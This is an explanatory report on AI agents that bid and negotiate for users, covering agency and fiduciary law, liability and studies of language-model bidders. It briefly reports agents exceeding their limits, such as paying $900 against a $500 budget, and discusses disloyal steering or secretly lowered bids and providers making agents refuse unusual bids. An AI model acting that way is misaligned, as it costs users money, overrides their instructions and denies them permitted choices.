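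That leaves the agent some judgment when the instructions are vague. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant whose boss tells him at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. He picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. He probably has authority for this, because his boss stressed the urgency and did not mention the cost. "I would hate to lose it" gives the guitar buyer's agent similar room to bid above the risk-neutral $500, but it would hardly let him bid $1,050 for a guitar that she values at $1,000.

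A false belief is harder to handle if the agent can't reach the principal. Suppose she orders a $60 bid "because there are three other bidders", and one of them drops out just before the auction closes. Her broker could argue that she would now want to bid $53.33, but he takes less legal risk by following the figure she named.

Under the Restatement, an agent must obey an instruction only if it is lawful. Oregon Realtors, a trade association, says the duty also excludes instructions that are unethical or conflict with the agent's other legal duties. None of these exceptions covers an instruction to place a bid that gives up 87 cents for more certainty.

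The principal can also authorize a correction in advance. If she tells her broker to ignore her nerves and bid whatever earns most on average, he obeys her by bidding $53.33. If he stands to gain from the change, he also needs her consent to that specific act or type of act, given after he has disclosed the facts that would affect her judgment. A general permission to "optimize" her bids would not cover a broker who raised them to earn a larger commission.

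An agent may not use the principal's confidential information for his own purposes or a third party's. This protects a negotiator's client whose caution the other side could exploit if it knew. An agent who acts for both sides of a deal must tell both of them that he does. A principal can limit what her agent must tell her, so a bidder who dreads regret can ask her broker not to tell her the winning price. When a firm is the principal, its agent must obey the employees it designates but owes his loyalty to the firm. A broker who learned that a firm's buyer was overbidding to avoid blame would therefore have reason to tell the firm.

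### Trustees and financial advisers

A trustee holds property for a beneficiary and usually doesn't take her orders. Under the prudent investor rule, which the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 sets out and most US states have adopted, a trustee must invest with reasonable care, skill and caution, in light of the trust's purposes and the beneficiary's circumstances. Courts judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, so a trustee may hold a risky asset that balances the others. Too much caution can also breach the rule, for example if a trustee leaves a young beneficiary's money in cash for decades. The person who sets up the trust can change the rule in the trust's terms, but the beneficiary's fear of loss is only one of the facts the trustee considers.

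An investment adviser falls between an agent and a trustee. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) describes the adviser's duties. An adviser must adopt the client's goals, but must also reasonably believe that the advice is in the client's best interest. For a private client, the adviser has to ask about her finances, experience and goals, and update the answers when her life changes. For an institution, the adviser can usually work from its investment mandate, such as an instruction to run a bond portfolio within set limits.

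The SEC applies the same duty to robo-advisers, which are automated services that recommend investments, often based on an online questionnaire. *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update on Robo-Advisers* (Silver and Moss, 2017) describes suggestions that the SEC's staff issued for these services in February 2017. The suggestions are not binding, but they address a problem that bidding agents share: a client may describe herself as cautious and then pick an aggressive portfolio.

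According to COMPLY's *SEC Issues Regulatory Compliance Guidance for Online Robo Advisers*, SEC staff asked whether a robo-adviser had taken steps to deal with inconsistent answers from clients, and suggested pop-up boxes to alert a client whose chosen portfolio doesn't fit her stated objective. JD Supra's *SEC Issues Guidance to Robo Advisers* adds that the robo-adviser should explain its recommendations. So a robo-adviser can let the client choose, as long as it recommends suitable investments and clearly warns her when her choice conflicts with her objective.

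### When willingness and ability conflict

A person's attitude to risk doesn't show how much she can afford to lose. The SEC expects advisers to consider whether a client is both able and willing to tolerate an investment's risks. EU law separates ability from willingness more explicitly. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules in force in September 2026. They require a firm that advises private clients in Germany or Austria, or manages their portfolios, to assess both their risk tolerance and their capacity to bear losses.

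Both requirements must be met, so the lower limit applies. Suppose three clients each have $100,000 and are choosing between the Charles Schwab portfolios described earlier, whose largest past losses were 14% and 44.4%. One client needs $80,000 for tuition next year.

| Client | Largest loss she can bear | Largest loss she will accept | Portfolio that passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, with a tuition bill | 20% | 50% | Conservative |
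| Timid, with no large bills | 50% | 15% | Conservative |
| Bold, with no large bills | 50% | 50% | Either |

The aggressive portfolio could leave the first client with $55,600, so an adviser can't recommend it, however much she likes risk. The adviser also can't recommend it to the timid client just because she could afford the loss, but he can explain what her caution is likely to cost and ask whether she wants to reconsider. If no investment fits both a client's willingness to take risk and her ability to bear losses, an EU firm must not recommend any.

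The firm also can't guess at missing information. Kurz and colleagues note that EU rules bar it from making a recommendation if it lacks the necessary information. Swiss law instead requires the firm to tell the client that it can't assess suitability.

A client who insists on the aggressive portfolio can often still buy it through a service that places orders without giving advice. EU firms must warn customers before selling them some complex products that seem inappropriate for them, but customers can still go ahead. The law restricts an adviser's recommendations more tightly than a client's use of her own money.

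None of these rules covers a lens, a guitar or a house, so they matter to a bidding agent mainly as a model for large purchases. A user who would pay anything for a house may be willing to take a financial risk she can't afford, and an agent that asked only about her willingness wouldn't learn that she can't afford it.

### Software and the deals it makes

An AI agent can't itself owe the duties of a legal agent, because the Restatement defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for another. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will keep to this view of AI agents, which can't pay damages or appear in court.

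Businesses have had little success avoiding liability by blaming their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

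An AI agent can make deals that bind its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted in some form, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects such contracts, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

Under the first of these laws, someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a seller's website can sometimes cancel the order if the site gave her no chance to correct it. The rule covers mistakes a person makes when dealing with someone else's software. A user would most need protection when her own agent misreads her attitude to risk, and the rule offers no obvious help with that.

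The law is less clear when an agent breaks its limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a test in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900. If a human agent had done this, the buyer might still have to pay. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a buyer is bound if her own words or conduct led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent could make the deal, even if the agent exceeded a spending limit the seller didn't know about. She could then try to recover the extra $400 from the human agent, but if the agent were software, she could only try to recover it from the provider.

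Courts would also have to decide how much a vague mandate permits. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which its Claude models traded employees' belongings after a brief interview with each owner. One agent bought its user a snowboard that he already owned. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks whether such a general mandate authorized each deal. Anthropic concluded that legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet". That seems too strong, because the US laws above cover whether software can form a contract, but it is a fairer description of the law on who pays when the software shows bad judgment.

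### What the provider owes

The provider is a legal person, so it could in principle be the user's agent, acting through the software. Providers have good reason to avoid this, and their terms of service typically offer the software "as is", cap their liability and make the user responsible for what she does with it. A clause that denies any agency relationship is not decisive, though, because courts look at how the parties actually deal with each other.

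A case about hotel bidding shows how hard it can be to prove an agency relationship. Priceline let customers name a price for a room without knowing which hotel they would get. DeMott recounts that it accepted an offer only if it could get the room for less, and that it kept the difference without telling customers. If a customer offered $150 for a room that cost Priceline $120, Priceline made $30 on top of its stated fee. If she offered $170 because she feared losing the room, Priceline made another $20.

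Customers sued Priceline, arguing that it was their agent and had breached its duty of loyalty. In 2013, a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the customers had not plausibly alleged an agency relationship. Someone who can change or cancel her AI agent's bids at any time has more control than a Priceline customer, who could only name a price and wait. She would have a better argument that the provider is her agent, but the provider could reply that it only supplied a tool that she operated.

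By contrast, the SEC says that an investment adviser and client can agree on the scope of the service but can't waive the adviser's fiduciary duty, however sophisticated the client is. If a provider's software counts as an investment adviser, the provider owes this duty regardless of its terms. When an agent bids on a lens, the user's protection depends mostly on her contract and on consumer law.

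The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has been the most explicit about AI agents. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

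One of its examples is a service whose agent asks customers what they want and finds the cheapest matching deals. The results have to fit the customer's criteria, and the business should disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. On the same principles, a provider would risk misleading a user if it advertised an agent as following her instructions but secretly lowered her bids. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper, warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", and says it is likely to be unlawful for an agent to steer consumers in ways that harm their economic interests.

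UK law also requires businesses to provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill. A business whose agent misread "I would hate to lose it" might fall short of that standard, although a court would first have to decide whether the consumer had bought a service or software. A repair firm using the same agent would have fewer of these protections, because they mainly cover consumers.

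The EU has rules against misleading and aggressive commercial practices, and its AI Act bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but neither creates a general duty of loyalty to the user. From December 9, 2026, EU countries must also apply new product-liability rules that treat software as a product. These cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as overpaying for a lens. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and users may try to sue under contract or product-liability law.

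Officials accept that the rules leave gaps. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that a forum of four UK regulators warned that autonomous systems make liability, consent and user control less clear. In June, the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reported the concern of Bill Foster, a Democratic US Representative, that the law is not ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent.

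### Proposals for fiduciary AI

Some scholars want AI agents to meet the standards of a loyal human agent. Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, though they don't think the law should treat software as a person. They find that computer science has largely overlooked loyalty and conflicts of interest. They propose that value alignment, the work of making AI systems act on people's real goals when the stated goals are incomplete, should address both. They also want agents to explain their planned actions so that users can prevent mistakes.

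Technical limits can also constrain an agent. An agent usually acts through an API, an interface that lets one program use another's services. An auction site's API could reject any bid above the user's limit, whatever the agent had concluded about her wishes. This would have prevented the $900 iPhone purchase, but it can't show whether a bid below the limit reflects her attitude to risk.

The law could instead place the duties on the provider. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's data, and he called such companies information fiduciaries. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that these companies' directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. The objection would apply strongly to a provider that earned a commission on sale prices and so gained from overbidding.

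Enforcement may also be difficult. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and penalties, which are normally used to keep human agents loyal, might not work for AI agents because their decisions are hard to interpret and happen at great speed and scale. Penalties can still influence the provider, but only if someone notices the breach, and a user who lost an auction for a lens would rarely know that her agent had lowered her bid.

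The proposals also leave open which kind of fiduciary providers should be. A provider with an agent's duty would warn the user and then place the $60 bid, while one with a trustee's duty might bid $53.33. A broad duty to act in users' "best interests" could therefore give providers a legal reason to overrule them, which would raise the objections to paternalism again. To avoid lawsuits under such a duty, providers might also make their AI agents refuse unusual bids or warn users repeatedly.

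The case for a narrower duty is stronger. A provider could avoid hidden commissions, keep the user's limits secret from sellers and disclose when it acts for both sides without deciding how cautious the user should be.

### Recording a mandate

These duties would be hard to enforce without a record of what the user authorized. Kurz and colleagues designed one for wealth managers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria who delegate work to AI. It separates what the client wants from claims about the world and names someone responsible for each item. The client's word is enough to establish a preference, but a claim about an outside debt may need other evidence. This matches the earlier distinction between tastes, such as the lens bidder's caution, and beliefs, such as her count of rivals.

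One example shows that a missing fact can matter more than an attitude to risk. An entrepreneur has €4 million to invest after selling a business and may have to make a large payment within a year. He can choose among three portfolios, which keep €0.4 million, €1.2 million or €2 million available. The second suits him best if the payment is €0.2 million, but only the third leaves him enough cash if it is €1.8 million. Unless he discloses the amount, no rule can guarantee the best choice in both cases. The third portfolio would cover either payment, but the system makes no recommendation until it knows the amount.

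A human then approves a specific recommendation based on specific evidence. If the evidence or the policy changes, the approval lapses. In the lens auction, the cautious user might approve a $60 bid against two rivals. If a third rival appeared, the same attitude to risk would imply a bid of about $65, so the agent would need new approval.

The record also helps to show whether the client failed to disclose something, the manager translated her disclosures badly into instructions, or the software departed from those instructions. Suppose the lens bidder chooses a setting called "cautious" because she wants to be sure of winning, but the provider has defined it as bidding low to avoid overpaying. The software could then follow its instructions and still bid against her wishes.

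Kurz and colleagues simulated eight decisions based on four invented mandates. Leaving out clients' debts led to two portfolios with too little cash, and mistranslating the balance between the client's and the manager's interests changed four choices that were otherwise permissible. In all of these cases, the software correctly optimized the inputs it was given. Because the simulation had no real clients, it doesn't measure how often such errors occur in practice.

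The most debatable part of the design is the explicit weight it gives the manager's own interests. Kurz and colleagues argue that these interests influence the service anyway, and that a reviewer can question them only if they are written down. The weight applies only among options that satisfy the legal duties. Even so, in six of the eight decisions the system chose a higher level of service than was best for the client. This cost clients between €1,178 and €2,264 each and gained the manager between €3,062 and €10,381.

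A US adviser could struggle to justify such a trade-off, because the SEC holds that disclosure and consent don't by themselves satisfy the duty to act in the client's best interest. A bidding agent's provider could still adopt the disclosure without the weight, by recording what it would earn from each bid it suggested. If it took a 10% commission on the sale price, the lens bidder would see that her $60 bid would earn the provider $6 if she won, compared with $5.33 for the risk-neutral bid.

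## What automated bidders do with their users' biases

An accurate record of a user's attitude to risk helps her only if the software bids according to it. Suppose an automated bidder acts for the lens bidder who thinks she has three rivals when she has two. A bid of $53.33 corrects her mistake, a bid of $60 repeats it, and a bid of $66 adds an error by the software.

### Bidding agents in real auctions

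Some early field evidence comes from a German website that ran pay-per-bid auctions, in which the price starts at zero. Each bid costs a nonrefundable €0.50, usually raises the price by one cent and adds 10 to 20 seconds to the clock. The last person to bid wins and pays the final price. In most of the site's auctions, losers could then buy the same product at a posted price, minus what they had spent on bids. Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman (2012), in *Beating Irrationality*, analyzed 6,995 of these auctions from 2009 and 2010.

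Herrmann and colleagues studied whether delegating bids to an agent would protect the user's later decision to buy from the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already spent money, time or effort on it. People could bid by hand or use a simple agent. The user set the number of bids and the price range, and the agent placed the bids at random moments. The agent had no part in the decision to buy.

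Herrmann and colleagues could not observe what a product was worth to each bidder, so they looked for purchases that would be irrational whatever the product was worth. The site bought its products from other online retailers, and its records showed what it had paid. Suppose the posted price is €400 and another retailer charges €340. A bidder who loses after spending €20 on bids can buy the product for the remaining €380. This purchase would count as irrational because she could buy the product for less elsewhere. If she had spent €70 on bids, she would pay only €330, and the purchase would be sensible.

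This method assumes that bidders could easily find the cheaper offer and had no reason to prefer the auction site. Herrmann and colleagues also tried a stricter version that counted only purchases above Amazon's price. The pattern was similar, but only 236 decisions remained, and the evidence for the agent's effect was weaker.

The main analysis covered 230 people who had 3,153 opportunities to make an irrational purchase and took 240 of them. Each extra bid raised the odds of an irrational purchase by about 10% for people who bid by hand and 5% for those who used the agent. These increases compound. After 67 bids, the average among people who bought, the odds were 533 times as high by hand and 62 times as high with the agent as for someone who had placed no bids by hand. The agent raised the odds for people who had placed fewer than 22 bids, which Herrmann and colleagues attribute to the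 effort of setting it up, but those people rarely bought.

The discount may explain part of the effect of past spending. Each bid makes the later purchase €0.50 cheaper, so people who had bid more also made a smaller mistake if they bought. The comparison between manual and automated bidding avoids this problem, because people who placed the same number of bids get the same discount.

Self-selection is harder to rule out, since calmer or more experienced people may be more likely to use an agent. The main analysis compared each person's decisions with one another, so stable traits can't explain the result. Matching bidders by experience and past behavior gave similar results. But the same person might bid by hand for products she badly wants and use the agent for the rest.

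In a simpler comparison of people who had placed the same number of bids on the same product, manual bidders made irrational purchases more than four times as often as agent users. But these people had placed only about five bids on average, and in that range the main analysis found agent users more likely to buy. Herrmann and colleagues call for experiments that assign the agent at random.

If the effect is real, the agent reduced its users' bias by bidding in their place. It followed their instructions exactly, even if the bids were unwise. A bidder who has an agent bid on a lens for her might likewise become less attached to the lens, whatever the agent bids.

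### A computed strategy for car dealers

*Explaining Early Bidding in Informationally-Restricted, Ascending-Bid Auctions* (Cho, Paarsch and Rust, 2024) studied bidders with more experience. A Korean rental company sold its used cars in two-minute online auctions, mostly to professional dealers. A dealer could not see his rivals' bids or how many rivals he had, only whether his own bid was the highest. He could learn something about the price so far from a low early bid, but bidding high early risked overpaying because the winner paid his own highest bid.

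Cho and colleagues used 533 auctions of one Hyundai model to estimate what each car was worth to each dealer, how often the dealer was distracted and how much effort he found it to place a bid. They found that dealers' first bids were too high, even after allowing for distraction and effort. They then computed the bids that would maximize expected profit for a bidder who was never distracted. In simulations, this strategy earned more than the dealers did.

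If every dealer used the strategy, nobody would bid early, each car would go to the dealer who valued it most, and prices would be 3% higher than they actually were. In the lens auction, by contrast, correcting everyone's bid lowers the price. This may be because overbidding in the lens auction doesn't change who wins, whereas the Korean auctions sometimes sold a car to a dealer who valued it less than a rival did. Software that saves a dealer money today may not do so once his rivals have it.

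No dealer used the strategy, and the model doesn't include an attitude to risk. If a dealer bid high because he feared losing a car, the model could overestimate how much he valued it. The strategy would then keep part of the bias it seemed to remove.

### How language models bid

A language model can bid without anyone programming a strategy, but it may make errors of its own. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, results last updated September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues compared five models with people in seven types of auction. They ran more than 1,000 auctions, mostly with three bidders, and told the models to maximize expected profit. The models were not bidding for a user, so any departure from the theoretical bid came from the models themselves.

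Some of the auctions were for items with a common value, meaning that the item is worth the same to every bidder but each can only estimate how much. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win these auctions and pay too much, a problem called the winner's curse. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are approximate because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from the summary statistics of published experiments.

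| Bidder | First-price, known value | Second-price, known value | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 32.3% |

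In first-price auctions with known values, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid too much, as people do. Their errors were about twice as large as the effect of the lens bidder's caution, which raised her bid to $60, 12.5% above the risk-neutral bid. An agent built on one of these models could bid more than she wanted even if its instructions did not account for her caution.

AI bidders' errors don't always match human ones. In second-price auctions, people mostly bid above their value, while GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid below it. A builder who lowered these models' bids to correct for the usual human bias would make the errors worse.

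GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly when it was given its own value for the item. It still made large errors in common-value auctions, based on only 30 bids in each format. An agent that bids well on a lens might therefore overpay for a used car whose condition is uncertain. GPT-5-mini also failed to complete any auction in which the price rose step by step, even though it wrote out the right strategy, because it never carried that strategy out.

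The wording of the auction's description also affected the models' errors. When Shah and colleagues described a sealed second-price auction as a rising clock with an automatic exit price, GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, but Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. All five models are well behind the best of late 2026, so a builder should treat these figures as reasons to test a model rather than as predictions of how it will bid.

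### Regret without a regretful user

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested 11 models with a version of Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok's regret experiment. They used each model to simulate 20 bidders and entered each bid in ten auctions. Some bidders then learned how much profit they had missed by losing, while others learned both this and how much they had overpaid when they won. People bid less when they see both figures than when they see only the first.

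Five of the 11 models did the same: DeepSeek-V3, the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the three largest of the four Qwen models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, the two smaller Llamas and the smallest Qwen did not. According to Zhang and colleagues, every bidder also saw the winning and second-highest bids. A bidder who cared only about profit could have worked out both figures from these bids, so displaying one of the figures gave such a bidder no reason to bid differently.

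A message that lists only missed profits may read like advice to bid more, so the result doesn't show that any model feels regret. Either way, a user's agent could start to bid higher after an auction site showed it the profits she had missed, even if she would never have felt loser regret herself. A seller who wanted higher bids would then only have to influence her agent. The builder can reduce this risk by having the software calculate both figures after every auction, whatever the site shows.

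Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model can reproduce the direction of a human effect without reproducing people's actual decisions. In this experiment, much of the difference between Llama 70B's bids and human bids came from a gap between their averages. Such a model can't be relied on to predict what a regretful user would bid.

### Instructions to be cautious or bold

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* tested how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet respond to instructions about risk when they act as sellers. Each model played 40 sellers, who set a minimum price in each of 60 second-price auctions. A high minimum can raise the sale price but may leave the item unsold, so a cautious seller should set a low minimum.

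Without any instruction about risk, the models' average minimums ranged from 16 to 23 on a 0–100 scale, compared with 27 for people. The minimums rose when the models were told to be risk-seeking but hardly changed when they were told to be risk-averse, so a cautious user would have got nearly the same agent as a user who said nothing. The low minimums did little harm, since the models earned slightly more than the human sellers.

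Zhang and colleagues found a similar tendency in a related experiment when they told models to maximize profit. Six models set average minimum prices of about 18 to 27, below the risk-neutral level of 42. The researchers did not tell the models how likely the item was to go unsold at each minimum, so the models may have misjudged the odds rather than acted cautiously.

The clearest evidence of software passing on human behavior comes from another part of *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*. The models saw a real person's first 30 decisions as a seller and then set the minimum prices for the remaining 30 rounds. The study measured how far their prices were from that person's on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance was 0.62 when the models had no record to follow, 0.31 when they were told to copy the person, and still about 0.40 when they were told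 to maximize profit and use the record only for reference. Explaining the best strategy to the models made no clear difference.

An agent with access to its user's old bids may therefore copy her mistakes even if she has asked it to do better. But the study did not measure the sellers' attitudes to risk, so it can't show how much of what the models copied was preference and how much was error.

"Cautious" also means different things in different sales. Caution should lower a seller's minimum price, raise a bid in a first-price auction and make no difference in a second-price one. In *Engineering Simplicity*, models instructed to be risk-averse bid lower in second-price auctions. A model that did the same in a first-price auction would move a cautious user's bid in the wrong direction. The instructions should therefore specify whether she fears losing the lens or paying too much for it.

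### Loss aversion from the prompt

Models can also pick up an attitude to risk from text. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offered GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B coin tosses that could win $6 or lose various amounts. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to losses relative to gains. They ran each test 100 times per model.

On its own, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. That figure rose to 1.79 after the model read the abstract of a review that put the human figure at 1.96, and was 1.04 after it read an abstract that put the human figure at 1.07. Qwen's figure ranged only from 1.05 to 1.17 across the same two abstracts. A person with a figure of 1.09 would accept an even chance of winning $6 or losing $5, but at 1.79 she would refuse it and give up an average gain of 50 cents.

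GPT-4o copied loss aversion even though the review described it as a bias. The prompt may explain part of this effect, because it told the models to use only the information in the text. That explanation applies less clearly to another test, in which the models read about an invented experiment. They became more loss-averse when it described loss-averse people, and an experiment with 43 people influenced them about as much as one with 10,583.

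Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that models acquire biases from descriptions of human behavior in their training data. Their experiments changed only the prompt, so they show that models can pick up a bias from a description, but not that this happens in training. A builder who describes a user's loss aversion in the prompt, hoping that the agent will correct it, may make the agent more loss-averse instead.

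GPT-4o copied less when it had to answer for all the coin tosses at once. The invented experiment then affected its choices only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying lost it no money on average. An agent might also do better if it compared all the possible bids before choosing one.

### Choosing the wrong bid after the right calculation

In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (November 2026), Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues tested six small reasoning models on a task that needs only arithmetic. They gave each model the bidder's value and a menu of five or seven bids, with the estimated chance of winning for each, and asked it to pick the bid with the highest expected profit. They built 216 menus from eBay prices and 216 from a simulated advertising market, and assumed that the winner pays what it bid.

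With reasoning fixed at 768 tokens (words or parts of words), the models' wrong answers on the eBay menus cost 7% to 17% of the profit that the calculator's bids earned. Some models ran out of tokens before evaluating every bid, and others wrote down figures that ranked the best bid first but then chose a different one. Arithmetic errors were rarely the main cause. The wrong answers tended toward the highest bid on the menu, wherever it appeared in the list.

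In the lens auction, such a model might correctly calculate that a bid of $53.33 earns more on average than $57 or $60, and then bid $60. The cautious user wants a $60 bid, so the error would look like respect for her attitude to risk, but the model would make the same bid for a user who had asked for the highest average profit.

Giving the models more tokens for reasoning largely fixed the problem. With a limit of 768 tokens, the six models achieved 42% to 85% of the improvement that a calculator would have brought over answering without reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the five models that Khaleti and colleagues tested at that limit achieved 91% to 100%.

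The results also depended on how the software asked for the bid. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the weakest model, rose from 42% to 84% at 768 tokens when the software marked the end of the reasoning before requesting a bid. Khaleti and colleagues also wrote a program that compares each bid with the figures in the model's reasoning. Replacing the flagged bids with the calculator's bids raised the range at 768 tokens to 84–100%.

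A bidding agent could use the same check, but the figures would have to reflect the user's attitude to risk. If the agent looked only at average profit, it would flag the cautious lens bidder's $60 bid as an error. It should instead compare what each bid is worth to her, which would rank the $60 bid first.

### Testing an agent with a real user

None of these studies measured a real user's attitude to risk and then let an agent bid for her. The pay-per-bid study had real users spending their own money, but did not measure their attitudes. In the laboratory studies, the models had no user, or had only a one-line instruction or a record of someone's past prices in place of one. The laboratory studies can show the errors a model introduces when it should be maximizing profit, but not how closely an agent's bids would reflect a particular user's caution. Ellis and Huang came closer because their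 agents chose for real people, but the agents chose only between lotteries and faced no rival bidders.

A builder can fill some of this gap by running the same agent with and without the user's attitude in its instructions. Suppose that, over many trials, the agent bids an average of $58 for the lens when told to maximize expected profit, and $59 when the instructions describe the cautious user. The $59 bid is close to the $60 she wants only because two errors nearly cancel. The agent should have bid $53.33 under the first instructions, so the model's own error added $4.67, and her caution then added only $1 instead of $6.67. If the provider later switched to a model without the first error but with the same weak response to her caution, the agent would bid $54.33. She would then win 66% of the time instead of 78%, with the same instructions.

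## What AI negotiators do with their users' instructions

In a sealed auction, an agent turns its user's instructions into a single bid. In a negotiation, it has to decide what to demand first, how fast to concede and when to stop, and few users' instructions cover all of this. These choices may or may not reflect the user's attitude to risk, and the model may add caution or boldness that she never asked for.

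### Attitudes passed on

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), studied how much a negotiation's results depend on who wrote the agent's instructions. Participants each wrote one strategy for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. They could test both in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before their agents negotiated with other participants' agents.

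The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to share. At a price of $20,500, the seller gained $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Each participant's bonus depended on their two agents' average gain.

Everyone who wrote instructions had the same facts and goal, yet their agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who haggled over the same car themselves. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents never saw them. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, explained 63%. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, eLLMo's summary of the study, attributes about 73% of the variation to who wrote the instructions. eLLMo sells simulated customers and promotes its skill at writing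 their instructions, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Imas and colleagues define machine fluency as the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's goal. They found that people differ significantly in this ability and that personal characteristics partly predict it. Two equally cautious sellers could therefore get different deals. One might tell her agent to accept any offer above $19,500 if the buyer seems about to leave, and otherwise to keep asking for more. The other might write "be careful", which her agent could interpret as advice to settle early or not to sell too cheaply.

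The experiment doesn't show how much an author's caution affected the final price. People paid for the same thing can differ in how willing they are to gamble for it, though Imas and colleagues reason that risk aversion should not affect the results because every participant had the same goal. Suppose the buyer offers $20,000, and holding out for $20,800 would succeed three times in four and otherwise end the talks. Holding out would gain the seller $2,100 on average instead of a certain $2,000, but a participant with the square-root curve would still want her agent to accept. According to eLLMo, the researchers measured participants' risk preferences, but the 17% figure combines these with all the other characteristics.

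An explicit instruction about risk can have a large effect when an agent acts alone. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Llama 3.3 70B a cautious, neutral or bold personality. The agents then chose among nine locations to search for food. Higher-numbered locations offered more food but a greater chance of a predator attack. The cautious agents chose location 3.1 on average, the neutral ones 4.5 and the bold ones 7.2. Predators caught them in 15%, 27% and 58% of rounds, respectively.

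### Attitudes lost

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested users' instructions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without asking anyone to approve a deal.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In the only one that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees were generally satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this. But they were volunteers from a company that makes AI agents, so other people might be less enthusiastic.

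Some employees wanted their agents to be friendly, while others wanted them to bargain hard. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who wanted an aggressive agent did not pay significantly less, and sellers who wanted one were not significantly more or less likely to sell.

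So the sellers' boldness seems to have affected the results mainly through the prices they named. Sellers who want to take a risk for a better deal may do better to give their agents a higher asking price than to tell them to be tough. But the experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect of tone.

A harsh tone can even backfire. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people from around the world competed to write the best instructions for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan reports that many entrants expected a ruthless agent to win, but cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

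Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its results and those of Imas and colleagues, who found that instructions matter a great deal. The results may differ because Imas and colleagues' participants wrote whole strategies and could revise them after seeing them fail, whereas Anthropic compared employees who asked for aggressive bargaining with those who did not. An agent could follow a detailed plan closely even if a general request to be tough had little effect on it.

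The choice of model had a clearer effect in Project Deal. In two of the four versions, each employee had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus made about two more deals per person than Haiku. Across all four versions, it sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. But Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference in their car negotiations.

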